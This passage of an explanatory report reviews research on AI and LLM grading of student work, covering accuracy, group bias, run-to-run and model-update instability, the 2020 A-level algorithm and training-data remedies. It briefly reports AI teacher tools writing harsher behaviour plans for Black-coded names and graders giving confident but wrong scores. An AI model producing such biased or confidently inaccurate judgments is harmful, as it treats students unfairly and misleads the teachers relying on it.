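| United Kingdom (YouGov) | 2026 | 80% | 6% |
| OECD countries (TALIS) | 2024 | 41% | 11% |

The American figure includes teachers who use AI only for written feedback, so the share who use it to propose a score may be lower. In English secondary schools, the share of teachers who mark with AI rose from 6% to 10% in a year. Wespieser gives a much higher figure, 46% of teachers who have used AI, but this conflicts with the other surveys and with the article's own conclusion that most use is not for marking.

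*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers from early 2026. In the survey, 58% said they had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had some, 36% said it encouraged them to grade with AI and 10% said it discouraged them.

### Studies in real courses

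Research in school classrooms has looked more at trust than at accuracy. *AI as a Teaching Partner*, a 2025 project with secondary teachers, found that students questioned the AI's scores, especially when a low grade came with positive comments. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a teacher describes asking students whether AI could grade all their work. They all said no, because they wanted to know that the teacher was reading it. Student complaints can expose a bad score, but each student sees only their own marks, and students confident in their English may be quicker to object.

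The best evidence on how a scoring tool used in schools performs by student group is still the research on MI Write and PEG, which found PEG less accurate for English learners but not clearly harsher on them. No comparable research seems to exist for the LLM products. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls for checks across demographic groups before schools put such graders into operation.

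Overall accuracy varies widely. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot of a tool called Mark My Works with 191 students, in which AI and human scores had no significant correlation. If every student had both scores, a correlation as low as 0.15 would have been significant, so the AI scores were almost no use for predicting the human ones. The same paper cites evaluations across several courses that used structured rubrics and found a high correlation.

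A tool's design can matter more than the model it uses. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam that students took by chatting with an LLM, while a second LLM updated the grade after each turn. When the researchers had another model regrade the full transcripts, it matched only 35% of the 40 original grades. The original model, given the full transcripts, also disagreed with its earlier grades, so the turn-by-turn method caused the mismatch. It gave too many top grades, apparently because it over-credited points that detailed follow-up questions had prompted. A group that received more of these questions could therefore have had an advantage, but 40 exams are too few to check.

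Agreement was much closer in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), which used Anthropic's coding agent to mark 20 handwritten university exams. The agent's totals differed from the human marker's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and were 0.68 marks higher on average. The researchers calculated these figures after reviewing the grades and correcting seven of the AI's and eleven of the human's. A teacher who accepted the AI's first output would not benefit from such a review.

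### University essays

Longer essays seem to be harder for LLMs to mark. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four prompting conditions. ChatGPT's average mark was higher than the human average in all but one case. It marked weak essays higher than humans did and strong essays lower, and for one essay the AI and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100.

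Corsi and colleagues tested three newer models on 761 psychology assignments and found that their marks also clustered too close to the middle. Averaging the models' marks did not fix this, because all three made the same error. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, every model scored an essay with a human mark of 75 several points lower on average. First-class marks start at 70, so some students could miss a First if a model marked their work instead of a person.

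The summary also suggests that the models did best at Cambridge and worst at Manchester Metropolitan because Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. But the paper gives standard deviations of 6.8 for Nottingham, 8.6 for Cambridge and 11.2 for Manchester Metropolitan, so Nottingham's marks were the most tightly bunched. Bunching also usually lowers QWK. The type of work may be a better explanation, since the Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams and the Manchester Metropolitan ones were all coursework.

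### A year with AI judges

No More Marking, a British company, uses comparative judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into scores. The company introduced a mix of human and AI judges in March 2025 and had used it to assess almost half a million pieces by students aged 5 to 16 by February 2026, according to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026).

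*The black box of AI assessment*, published on the company's website by its director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, reviews the first year of AI judging. AI judges make 90% of the decisions and people make the other 10%, enough for people to see every piece twice. Two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. Most of the biggest disagreements came from human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

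This is good evidence that the AI's judgments broadly reflect what people value, but weak evidence about groups, for which the article gives no results. If English learners wrote 15% of the pieces, about a quarter of random pairs would match a learner's piece with a non-learner's. If bias lowered the AI's agreement with people by 8 percentage points on those pairs, overall agreement would fall only from 85% to 83%.

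Christodoulou and Wheadon also point out that students' results correlate between sessions about as well with AI judges as with human ones. But a judge that penalised the same students every time would also produce consistent results. The human decisions help the company monitor the AI, but if all decisions count equally, roughly nine-tenths of any AI bias would remain in the scores.

The article acknowledges that AI still struggles with writing unlike its training data, which could affect small groups most. The company is in an unusually good position to test this because it has half a million pieces of writing with human decisions on all of them, but it would need schools to supply the group records.

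### Outside assessments

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, rated AI teacher assistants a "moderate risk" after assessing products from Google, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. Its report *AI Teacher Assistants* warns that new teachers may be comfortable with the technology but lack the experience to judge its output.

The assessment's best-known finding on racial bias concerned behaviour plans, not scores. According to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, testers asked for plans for students with typically white or Black names. The plans for white-coded names focused on calming the situation, while those for Black-coded names recommended "immediate" responses. The companies said they could not reproduce this. The finding is a reason to test whether names affect scores,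 but names could affect a tool's behaviour plans without affecting its essay marks.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers grading by the version of Gemini that Google offers to schools. Testers found that its grades did not match the teacher's rubric or what students of that age should be able to do, yet its tone was confident. The report gives an example of this but no error rate. It rates fairness a "moderate risk", but the evidence for that rating comes from lesson plans and images.

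Fakokunde (2025), in *Ethics, Privacy, and Transparency in AI‐Assisted Teaching*, examined the public documents of another grading tool, Notegrade.ai. The company claims its scores are unbiased, but Fakokunde found no public evidence that it had tested them for bias by gender, social background or language. The documents explain little about how the scoring works, and the terms of service place liability on users. An audit of documents can't show whether the scores are biased. The company may have run tests without publishing them, but a school choosing a tool would have no published results to check.

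### A vendor's own figures

In November 2026 CoGrader announced a study of its grader for Texas practice essays. The press release, EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), reports that the tool came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses and matched it exactly on 80.4%. Two trained raters gave the same score 63% to 75% of the time.

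Coming within one point is easy on a short scale. Many of Texas's short questions are worth two points, so a grader that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point on them. The release gives within-one-point rates of 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, so about 62% of the responses must have been short answers.

The comparison with human raters may also be uneven, because the tool's 80.4% includes short answers, while CoGrader's range for people may come mainly from essays, which are harder to agree on. In the state's random sample from 2024, two raters matched on 84.8% of short answers, well above that range.

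The test responses came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials. CoGrader also puts released scoring guides in the prompt to calibrate the tool, and it doesn't say in the release whether it kept the test responses out. Even if it did, examples that a state chooses to illustrate each score are probably clearer than ordinary homework.

The release has no results by student group, and its headline figures could hide a severe bias. For example, a tool might match the human score for everyone except English learners, whose work it always scores one point too low. If English learners wrote 15% of the responses, the tool would match the human score exactly 85% of the time and be within one point 100% of the time, which is better than CoGrader on both measures.

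### Why a teacher can't see a modest bias

Suppose a teacher scores every essay before looking at the tool's scores. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The differences between them then have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ between two groups' average differences, at the usual 5% significance level, the teacher needs this many students in each group:

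$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.4}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 630 students per group, or 42 classes of 30 with 15 students from each group.

| Students in each group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 15 (one class) | 0.65 |
| 65 (a teacher with 130 students) | 0.31 |
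| 250 (a large school) | 0.16 |
| 630 | 0.10 |

A gap between two groups is harder to detect when the groups differ in size. If only 13 of a teacher's 130 students are English learners, the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.31 to 0.52.

In a single class, a statistical test would detect a true gap of 0.1 points only about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would wrongly flag a fair tool. Looking through the essays wouldn't help much. If scores are whole numbers and the tool is never off by more than a point, a fair tool would score about three of 15 learners' essays too high and three too low, while a tool that took off 0.1 points on average would score about two too high and four too low.

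Adding students helps detect a scoring gap between groups more than marking extra essays by the same students, since a tool that gives a student the wrong mark because of their style will probably do so again. A more accurate tool also helps, but not enough. On the 20 handwritten exams, the differences between Claude Code's marks and the human marker's had a standard deviation of about 0.73 marks. Even with differences that small, two groups of ten would reveal only a gap of about 0.9 marks or more out of 20, which is a third of a standard deviation in the students' scores.

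### Do teachers correct the proposed score?

Teachers can still catch large errors in individual essays if they have time to look. CoGrader says its tool cuts the time per essay from five minutes to two or three. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 400-word essay takes 100 seconds to read, which leaves between 20 and 80 seconds to check the score and edit the comments.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a wrong score. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In some cases four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in others only one was correct, so it was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

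When teachers saw a proposed mark that was too harsh, their own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. When the proposed mark was too lenient, who or what they thought had proposed it made no significant difference. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate that attributing a harsh mark to AI increased teachers' error by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

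The label on a proposed score may matter less than the score itself. Even when teachers thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, their own marks were off by almost half of its three-point error, although they could see which answers were right. Some may have thought that four correct answers out of five deserved less than an 8. The experiment had no group that marked without a proposed score, so it can't show whether the proposed mark influenced teachers or they would have marked that low anyway. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment with school teachers, includes such a group.

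Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, teachers with postgraduate degrees and teachers confident with technology were least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. These teachers may also be the first to adopt the tools. Two classes given the same harsh scores by the same tool could end up with different grades if one teacher corrects more of the scores.

The Greek teachers marked invented work by a student they didn't know. In a real class, a teacher might correct more errors out of concern for the student, or bring in their own biases. *Teacher Biases and AI*, another registered experiment, is designed to test whether access to AI narrows or widens the differences in teachers' grades when only the student's name changes.

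Deference also affects the data that vendors collect. A company with thousands of classes would have more than enough students to detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations by comparing proposed scores with teachers' final scores. But if teachers leave half of each error in place, the comparison will show only half of any bias. A real gap of 0.15 would look like 0.075 and fall within the usual limit of 0.1. To measure the bias properly, the company would need some teachers to score the work before seeing the tool's proposal.

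## Does the same work get the same score on another run, task or year?

A teacher who doubts an LLM's score can submit the essay again and may get a different score. This inconsistency also matters when a school compares two classes or two years' intakes, because the comparison is valid only if the same work would get the same score in both.

### Running the same essay again

A feature-based engine such as e-rater applies fixed weights to the features of a text, so the same essay always gets the same score. A trained neural engine also has fixed weights. An LLM writes its score one token at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

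In *One Model to Score Them All?*, Horbach, Mora Melanchthon and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of system on 4,593 essays by learners of English. The LLMs were highly accurate and the feature-based models were competitive, but GPT-5's scores varied substantially between runs. The three kinds also made errors on different essays, so a school that switches from one to another may change many students' scores even if overall accuracy stays the same.

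The simplest measure of stability is the share of students whose total is identical on every run. For *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models each grade the same 23 machine-learning assignments five times:

| Model | Students with the same total on all five runs | Largest difference for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 3.0 points |
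| GPT-5 | 13% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 6.5 points |

Hajizada and colleagues link the difference to temperature, which can be set to 0 in GPT-4.1 but could not go below 1 in the GPT-5 models they used. These models also differ in many other ways, so changing the temperature of a single model would be a better test.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero on a smaller set of essays removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. Temperature therefore causes much of the variation, but setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical scores. Even GPT-4.1 gave about a third of the students a different total on at least one run.

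Consistency also depends on how a tool builds up its score. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 handwritten geometry scripts from a Belgian entrance exam four times. The model only decided whether each script met each of 28 criteria, and ordinary software added up the points. Scores differed between two runs by an average of 0.58 points out of 40, and 49% of students got the same total in all four runs. The least stable criteria came from an open-ended proof, where the model had to judge whether an argument was sufficient.

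Researchers often summarise stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between students rather than between runs. In the geometry exam, the ICC was 0.99 even though 30 of the 435 students had totals that varied by more than 3 points between runs. It was so high because the students' scores were widely spread. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found the same pattern in short answers, where DeepSeek's scores were the most stable but GPT's correlated most strongly with the official ones.

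Choosing a different LLM can change scores more than running the same one again. In Sunkavalli's data, repeated runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, while differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7%. On average, the harshest model scored the same essays 219 points lower than the most lenient one. Averaging several runs of a model reduces the random variation in its scores but doesn't correct for its severity.

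### Random variation near a pass mark

Suppose a six-point exam has a pass mark of 3, students' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an LLM's scores for any one essay have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs. Relative to the spread of students' scores, that is roughly the variation in the Brazilian essays.

An essay that would average 4 over many runs passes almost every time, but one that would average 3.1 passes only 63% of the time. If two students each hand in an essay of that lower quality, there is a 47% chance that one passes and the other fails.

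In the Belgian geometry exam, 23 of the 435 scripts (5.3%) passed on some runs and failed on others. Most of the 23 were probably borderline, since most scripts varied by no more than 2 points between runs. Schaus and Ronval conclude that only borderline scripts were affected, because the 23 averaged 19.88 points and the pass mark was 20. The average isn't enough to show that, since a script with two scores of 16 and two of 24 would also average 20.

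This kind of luck affects a group more if many of its members are near the pass mark. In the invented exam where English learners average 2.7 and other students 3.1, the chance that two runs disagree about whether a student passes is:

| Pass mark | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 8.9% |

Although the LLM scores every essay in the same way, at a pass mark of 2 an English learner's result is 40% more likely than another student's to depend on the run. At a pass mark of 4, the other students' results are more likely to depend on it. An audit of pass rates would show little of this, because the students who pass by chance mostly offset those who fail by chance. At a pass mark of 2, random variation lowers the English learners' pass rate only from 75.8% to 74.9%.

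Random variation in scores also favours students with the money or confidence to appeal for another run, as with rescoring in Texas. If a student whose essay averages 3.1 has it scored twice and keeps the better result, the chance of reaching the pass mark of 3 rises from 63% to 86%.

### Earlier essays in the same conversation

When a teacher grades a whole class in one chat, the LLM receives all the earlier essays and grades along with each new essay. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this history on grades for reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports three ways: each in a new conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order by file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs for each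 method.

| Comparison | ICC |
|---|---|
| New conversations and alphabetical order | 0.37 |
| New conversations and reverse order | 0.51 |
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.53 |

When the same model graded all 180 reports repeatedly without any conversation history, the ICC between runs was at least 0.67. Averages of three runs should be steadier than single runs, so the lower figures in the table are probably due to the history. Grades in either long conversation differed significantly from those in new conversations. Grades from the two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but they ranked the students differently, so a student's grade could depend on a file name.

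Zhou and colleagues also conclude that history moves an LLM away from human standards, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Of the 12 reports with low human grades, the LLM also placed five (42%) in its bottom fifth with new conversations, four (33%) in alphabetical order and three (25%) in reverse.

The order of scored examples can matter too. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B several example texts before each exam text. The model graded too low when the examples ran from best to worst and too high when they ran from worst to best. Its grades seem to have shifted toward those of the most recent examples. Human raters tend to shift in the opposite direction. Schaus and Ronval cite research in which an average script got higher marks after weak scripts and lower marks after strong ones.

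Zhou and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each batch to limit the effect of other students' work on a grade. Students within a batch could still affect one another's grades, so a separate conversation for each student is safer.

### A new task

Human scores are expensive, so a school might want to use an engine on a task it wasn't trained to score. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* measured how this affects scoring, using 20,626 PERSUADE essays on 12 tasks. It compared five methods trained on the task they scored with four methods that relied on human scores from the other 11 tasks.

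The best engine trained on the task it scored, a shortened version of BERT, had an average QWK of 0.811. The best engine trained on other tasks averaged 0.744, using general features such as grammatical errors and readability. Neural methods did worse on new tasks. One averaged 0.450, with a QWK of only 0.090 on its worst task.

The loss also varied between tasks. The feature-based engine's QWK was 0.018 below BERT's on one task and 0.092 below on another. If an exam lets students choose between two such tasks, those who choose the one with the larger loss may get less accurate scores for a reason they can't know about.

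The study also concludes that engines trained on the task are more often biased by students' economic status. Much of that result comes from one old neural model, SKIPFLOW-LSTM. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of 12, with a significant difference on each fairness measure.

| Measure | Trained on the task | Trained on the task, without SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
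| Overall score accuracy | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overall score difference | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Conditional score difference | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Without that model, engines trained on the task look fairer on two of the three measures. They still do worse on the third, the conditional score difference, but random rater error creates a false difference on that measure, and this false difference is easier to detect when the engine makes fewer errors. So the study gives little reason to think that training on other tasks makes an engine fairer.

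An LLM needs no training on the task, but its severity can still change from one task to the next. In Sunkavalli's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points out of 1,000 higher than human raters did, but it scored four sets of American essays lower than human raters did, by an average of 19% of the scale. The language, the rubric and the human raters all differed, so the essay topics alone may not explain the reversal. On the same essays, asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores shifted some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation. A teacher who uses a new rubric for the next assignment may therefore get lower scores even if the class writes just as well.

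### A new year's students

*A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), a National Academies report on the main national tests in American schools, lists consistency across years as an advantage of automated scoring because engines "do not drift". An unchanged engine does give the same essay the same score, but students and the way they write change over the years.

Shrinkage towards the mean also makes any change in the intake look smaller than it is. The engine that keeps 0.8 of each essay's distance from the average would show a 0.2-point improvement since last year as 0.16 points.

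Students also adapt to the test. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes software that looks for memorised templates in answers to an English test. The detection rate fell steadily for months after the software's release. The developers checked recent answers and social media and found that test-takers had moved to new templates. Each update made the detection rate jump again. An answer that used a new template could therefore escape detection just before an update but be caught just after it.

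Changes like this make it harder to use an engine as a fixed standard. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated e-rater as a way to keep the GRE writing scale stable. If human and e-rater averages move apart over several years, the human raters may have become harsher or more lenient. Students may also have learned to write in a way that raises e-rater's scores more than human scores.

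Human raters also drift, though perhaps not by much. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 journal article on one testing programme. Raters became slightly harsher on some essay traits and moderately more lenient on others, but together these shifts changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated sells scoring services, so it has an interest in this result.

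### How testing programmes hold a standard steady

The oldest check is to rescore some work from an earlier year, known as anchor papers. In 2020, for example, NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reported how closely new scores for nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 matched the original ones. If this year's raters give the anchor papers lower scores than they first received, scoring has become harsher. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, the average difference determines how much a programme adjusts the new scores.

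The choice of anchor papers can create a false difference. Programmes often pick equal numbers from each score level, which gives an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Suppose the whole intake averaged 2.7, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.75. Some of the papers with high scores had generous raters the first time, so a second set of raters with exactly the same standard would give an average of:

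$$2.7 + 0.75\,(3.5 - 2.7) = 3.3$$

The raters would appear to have become 0.2 points harsher even though nothing had changed. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, recommend a comparison that avoids this. For example, the programme rescores papers that first got a 5 and compares the new scores with those a second rater gave such papers in the original year. The same method can compare an old engine with its replacement. If the scoring has changed too much, the programme may have to treat the question as new or drop it.

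An unchanged engine will give anchor papers exactly the same scores as before, so they can't reveal a problem with it. Finding one requires fresh human scores for this year's work. According to the National Academies, the plan for the American national tests was to have people score 5% to 10% of the responses to each engine-scored question. The human raters may have drifted, so the programme also needs to have them score anchor papers.

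If the engine's scores match the raters' scores less closely than before, the developer can retrain the engine on recent responses, as Texas does every spring. Retraining adjusts the engine to how students write now, but also to any new harshness in this year's raters.

The final adjustment is equating, which corrects for differences in difficulty between two versions of a test. One common method is to include some of the same questions in both years. If this year's students do as well as last year's on those questions but 0.3 points worse on the essay, the programme assumes that the essay task was harder and compensates. As in Texas, this adjustment could hide the fact that the scoring engine has become harsher, and it can't correct errors that affect only some students.

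### When the supplier changes the model

A testing programme decides when to retrain its own engine. A school that uses an LLM over the internet depends on the supplier, which can replace the model at any time. Sunkavalli measured how much five changes of model shifted the average score of the same 977 essays:

| Change of model | Average shift (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
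| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts went in both directions, even within one model family, so a school can't predict the next shift from the last. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, scores would fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with no change in the students' writing. Users could choose between these named versions, so the figures show how large the effect of an unannounced update could be, but not how often such updates happen.

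An update can also change individual results without moving the average. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested how well AI tools classified 12 maths tasks, then repeated the test seven weeks later. Google had meanwhile replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's overall accuracy stayed about the same, but it got different tasks right. Coteach, a product for teachers, became clearly less accurate, but its model version isn't public, so the study couldn't determine whether an update was responsible. With only 12 tasks, ordinary variation between runs could explain some of this, and classifying tasks isn't the same as scoring students' work.

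Most of the usual safeguards depend on knowing when the scoring changed. A yearly anchor check misses a model update that the supplier makes a week later. A customer without access to the model's weights can't retrain it. They can still adjust the scores with a formula, but a formula fitted to the old version will be wrong for the new one. Equating fails if the update comes midway through an exam period. Suppose an update lowers scores by 0.3 points after half the students have been scored. The overall average falls by 0.15, so equating adds 0.15 to everyone's score. The first half's scores are then 0.15 points too high and the second half's 0.15 too low.

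The programme can still detect the shift with fresh human scores if it analyses them by date. In this example, the average for the whole exam period would show only half of the shift.

Frequent anchor checks also work, and they can be done with few essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. With 100 human-scored anchor essays for each version, a new adjustment removed the false 133-point decline on average and was usually within 13 points. The school needs to have saved the old version's scores, because that version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the study.

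An open-weight model on the school's own computers avoids the problem, since the supplier can't change that copy. The school then has to decide for itself when an old model is no longer good enough.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

Any method of keeping standards steady can do harm if it controls the average too tightly. The clearest example comes from England in 2020, when an algorithm standardised grades that teachers had proposed, without scoring any student's work.

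The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which decide most university places. For each subject, schools proposed a grade for every student and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The proposed grades were much higher than the previous year's results. Ofqual, the exams regulator, wanted an A in 2020 to mean the same as an A in 2019, so for larger classes it set the proposed grades aside and kept the rankings.

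It then worked out how many students in each school should get each grade:

$$\text{share of students} = C + r\,(q - p)$$

Here $C$ is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years, and $r$ is the share of students with earlier exam results on record. The term $q$ is the share of this year's students that national patterns would predict to get the grade, given their earlier results, and $p$ is the same prediction for the school's past students.

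Suppose 8% of a school's past students got an A or higher in history. This year's 25 students did better in their earlier exams, which raises the predicted share by 5 percentage points, and 80% of them have those earlier results on record. The formula gives 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 12%, or three students. Before a final adjustment to national results, the student ranked fourth gets a B at best. An outstanding student could get a lower grade because of how earlier students at the school had done, and a student at the bottom of the ranking could fail because the school usually had at least one fail in past years.

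The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave students in classes of about five or fewer their teachers' grades. In classes between that size and about 15, the teachers' grades counted for less as the class got larger, and in classes above 15 or so they didn't count at all. Because teachers had been generous, students in small classes gained. Private schools have more small classes, which probably helps to explain why their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

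When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Compared with the teachers' grades, the proportion of students with a C or better was about 10 percentage points lower among the poorest students and about 8 points lower among the richest. Teachers may have overestimated the poorer students by more, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the algorithm was biased against them. But a student whose university had withdrawn an offer could reasonably object that nobody had looked at their work.

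Students protested, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The share of grades at A or above was about 25% in 2019, about 28% under the algorithm and about 38% after the change, so universities could no longer treat an A from 2020 as equivalent to an A from 2019.

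## Can human review or better training data repair unfair scores?

England's repair of its 2020 results led to many more top grades. An exam board that wants to keep both its scoring engine and its standard needs a more precise remedy. It can change the training data or the training method, correct the scores afterwards, or have people check some of them.

### More responses from a scarce group

Collecting and scoring more work from the group can remedy the scarcity, but finding strong work requires scoring many answers. On the California Science Test, 3.76% of English learners' answers get high scores, so finding 20 more strong answers means scoring about 530 answers by learners. If the programme can't tell in advance which students are English learners, it has to score about 3,500 answers.

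Wang and colleagues trained BERT on about 1,400 responses to each of five science items, including only 5 to 26 strong answers by learners, and measured the effect of adding 20 more from different sources. These sources included copies of existing answers, paraphrases by GPT-4o, and real answers. For their own method, BRIDGE, GPT-4o rewrote the content of a strong answer by another student in the style of a real learner's answer. A second model then discarded the results that looked artificial.

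The table shows how much further apart the engine put learners and other students than human raters did, averaged over the five items.

| Answers added | Extra gap in average score (0–2 scale) | Extra gap in rate of high scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 20 copies | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 20 paraphrases | 0.017 | 1.3 |
| 20 real answers | 0.008 | 0.9 |
| 20 BRIDGE answers | 0.005 | 0.7 |

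Copies and paraphrases didn't help, presumably because they add little to the engine's existing training data. Real and BRIDGE answers helped on average, but neither reduced the gap in high scores on the item where it was largest. The average gap was already tiny, and the study doesn't report how often each engine missed a strong answer by a learner.

BRIDGE assumes that content and style can be separated. That is reasonable for a science answer, but much less so for an essay in which raters also score the language.

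### Rebalancing and reweighting

Rebalancing gives each group an equal share of the training set without collecting new answers. Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024), in *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, tested it at ETS on 13 state science questions. They trained BERT on either about 1,000 randomly chosen answers or about 550 answers split equally among white, Hispanic, Asian and all other students. Overall, balancing neither improved nor worsened fairness. One of the two balanced versions did better in a few of the worst cases, such as a question on which every engine under-scored Asian students.

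The design was unlikely to show much more than that. Asian students were about 10% of the test-takers, so the random set had about 100 of their answers and the balanced set about 140. Balancing mostly meant removing Hispanic students' answers, which fell from about 500 to 140. The engines did nearly as well with half the data, which is useful for a programme with a small budget. But the experiment can't show what happens when the training set has several times as many answers from a scarce group. Guo and colleagues' equal mix of learners and other students doesn't settle this either.

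Reweighting keeps all the data and makes errors on one group's work count more during training. It can stop an engine from ignoring a group, but it adds no information, because counting an essay 6.5 times doesn't provide any new examples of that group's work.

### Synthetic essays at ETS

Badola, Zhang and Li tested whether an LLM can supply the missing essays in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (August 2026). They used 12,875 PERSUADE essays on seven tasks, 46% of them by white students and about 4% by Asian students. They set aside 2,000 for testing and trained a small DeBERTa engine on the rest.

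The researchers then sent 4,800 requests each to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Every request contained five real essays with the same score, all by students of one racial or ethnic group. It asked the model to guess the writers' race, then write new essays in their style that deserved that score. After removing faulty output, the researchers had about 5,000 essays from GPT-4 and 5,500 from GPT-4o. They left out the essays based on white students' writing and sorted each model's remaining essays by whether the guess was right, which produced four sets. They then retrained the engine separately on the real essays plus each set.

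The table gives each group's SMD, where a positive number means the engine scored higher than human raters did.

| Training data | Essays added | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | All | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 1,249 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 2,764 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.829 |
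| GPT-4o, right guess | 1,182 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 3,035 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.833 |

Most of this improvement came from removing an error that all groups shared. The original engine over-scored every group by a similar amount, with SMDs from 0.146 to 0.178. Subtracting 0.15 standard deviations from every score would have left each group within about 0.03 of zero, without synthetic essays or data on students' race. The gap between the highest and lowest SMDs was 0.03 at first and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, so the groups did not move closer together. White students' SMD also fell, though nobody added essays in their style.

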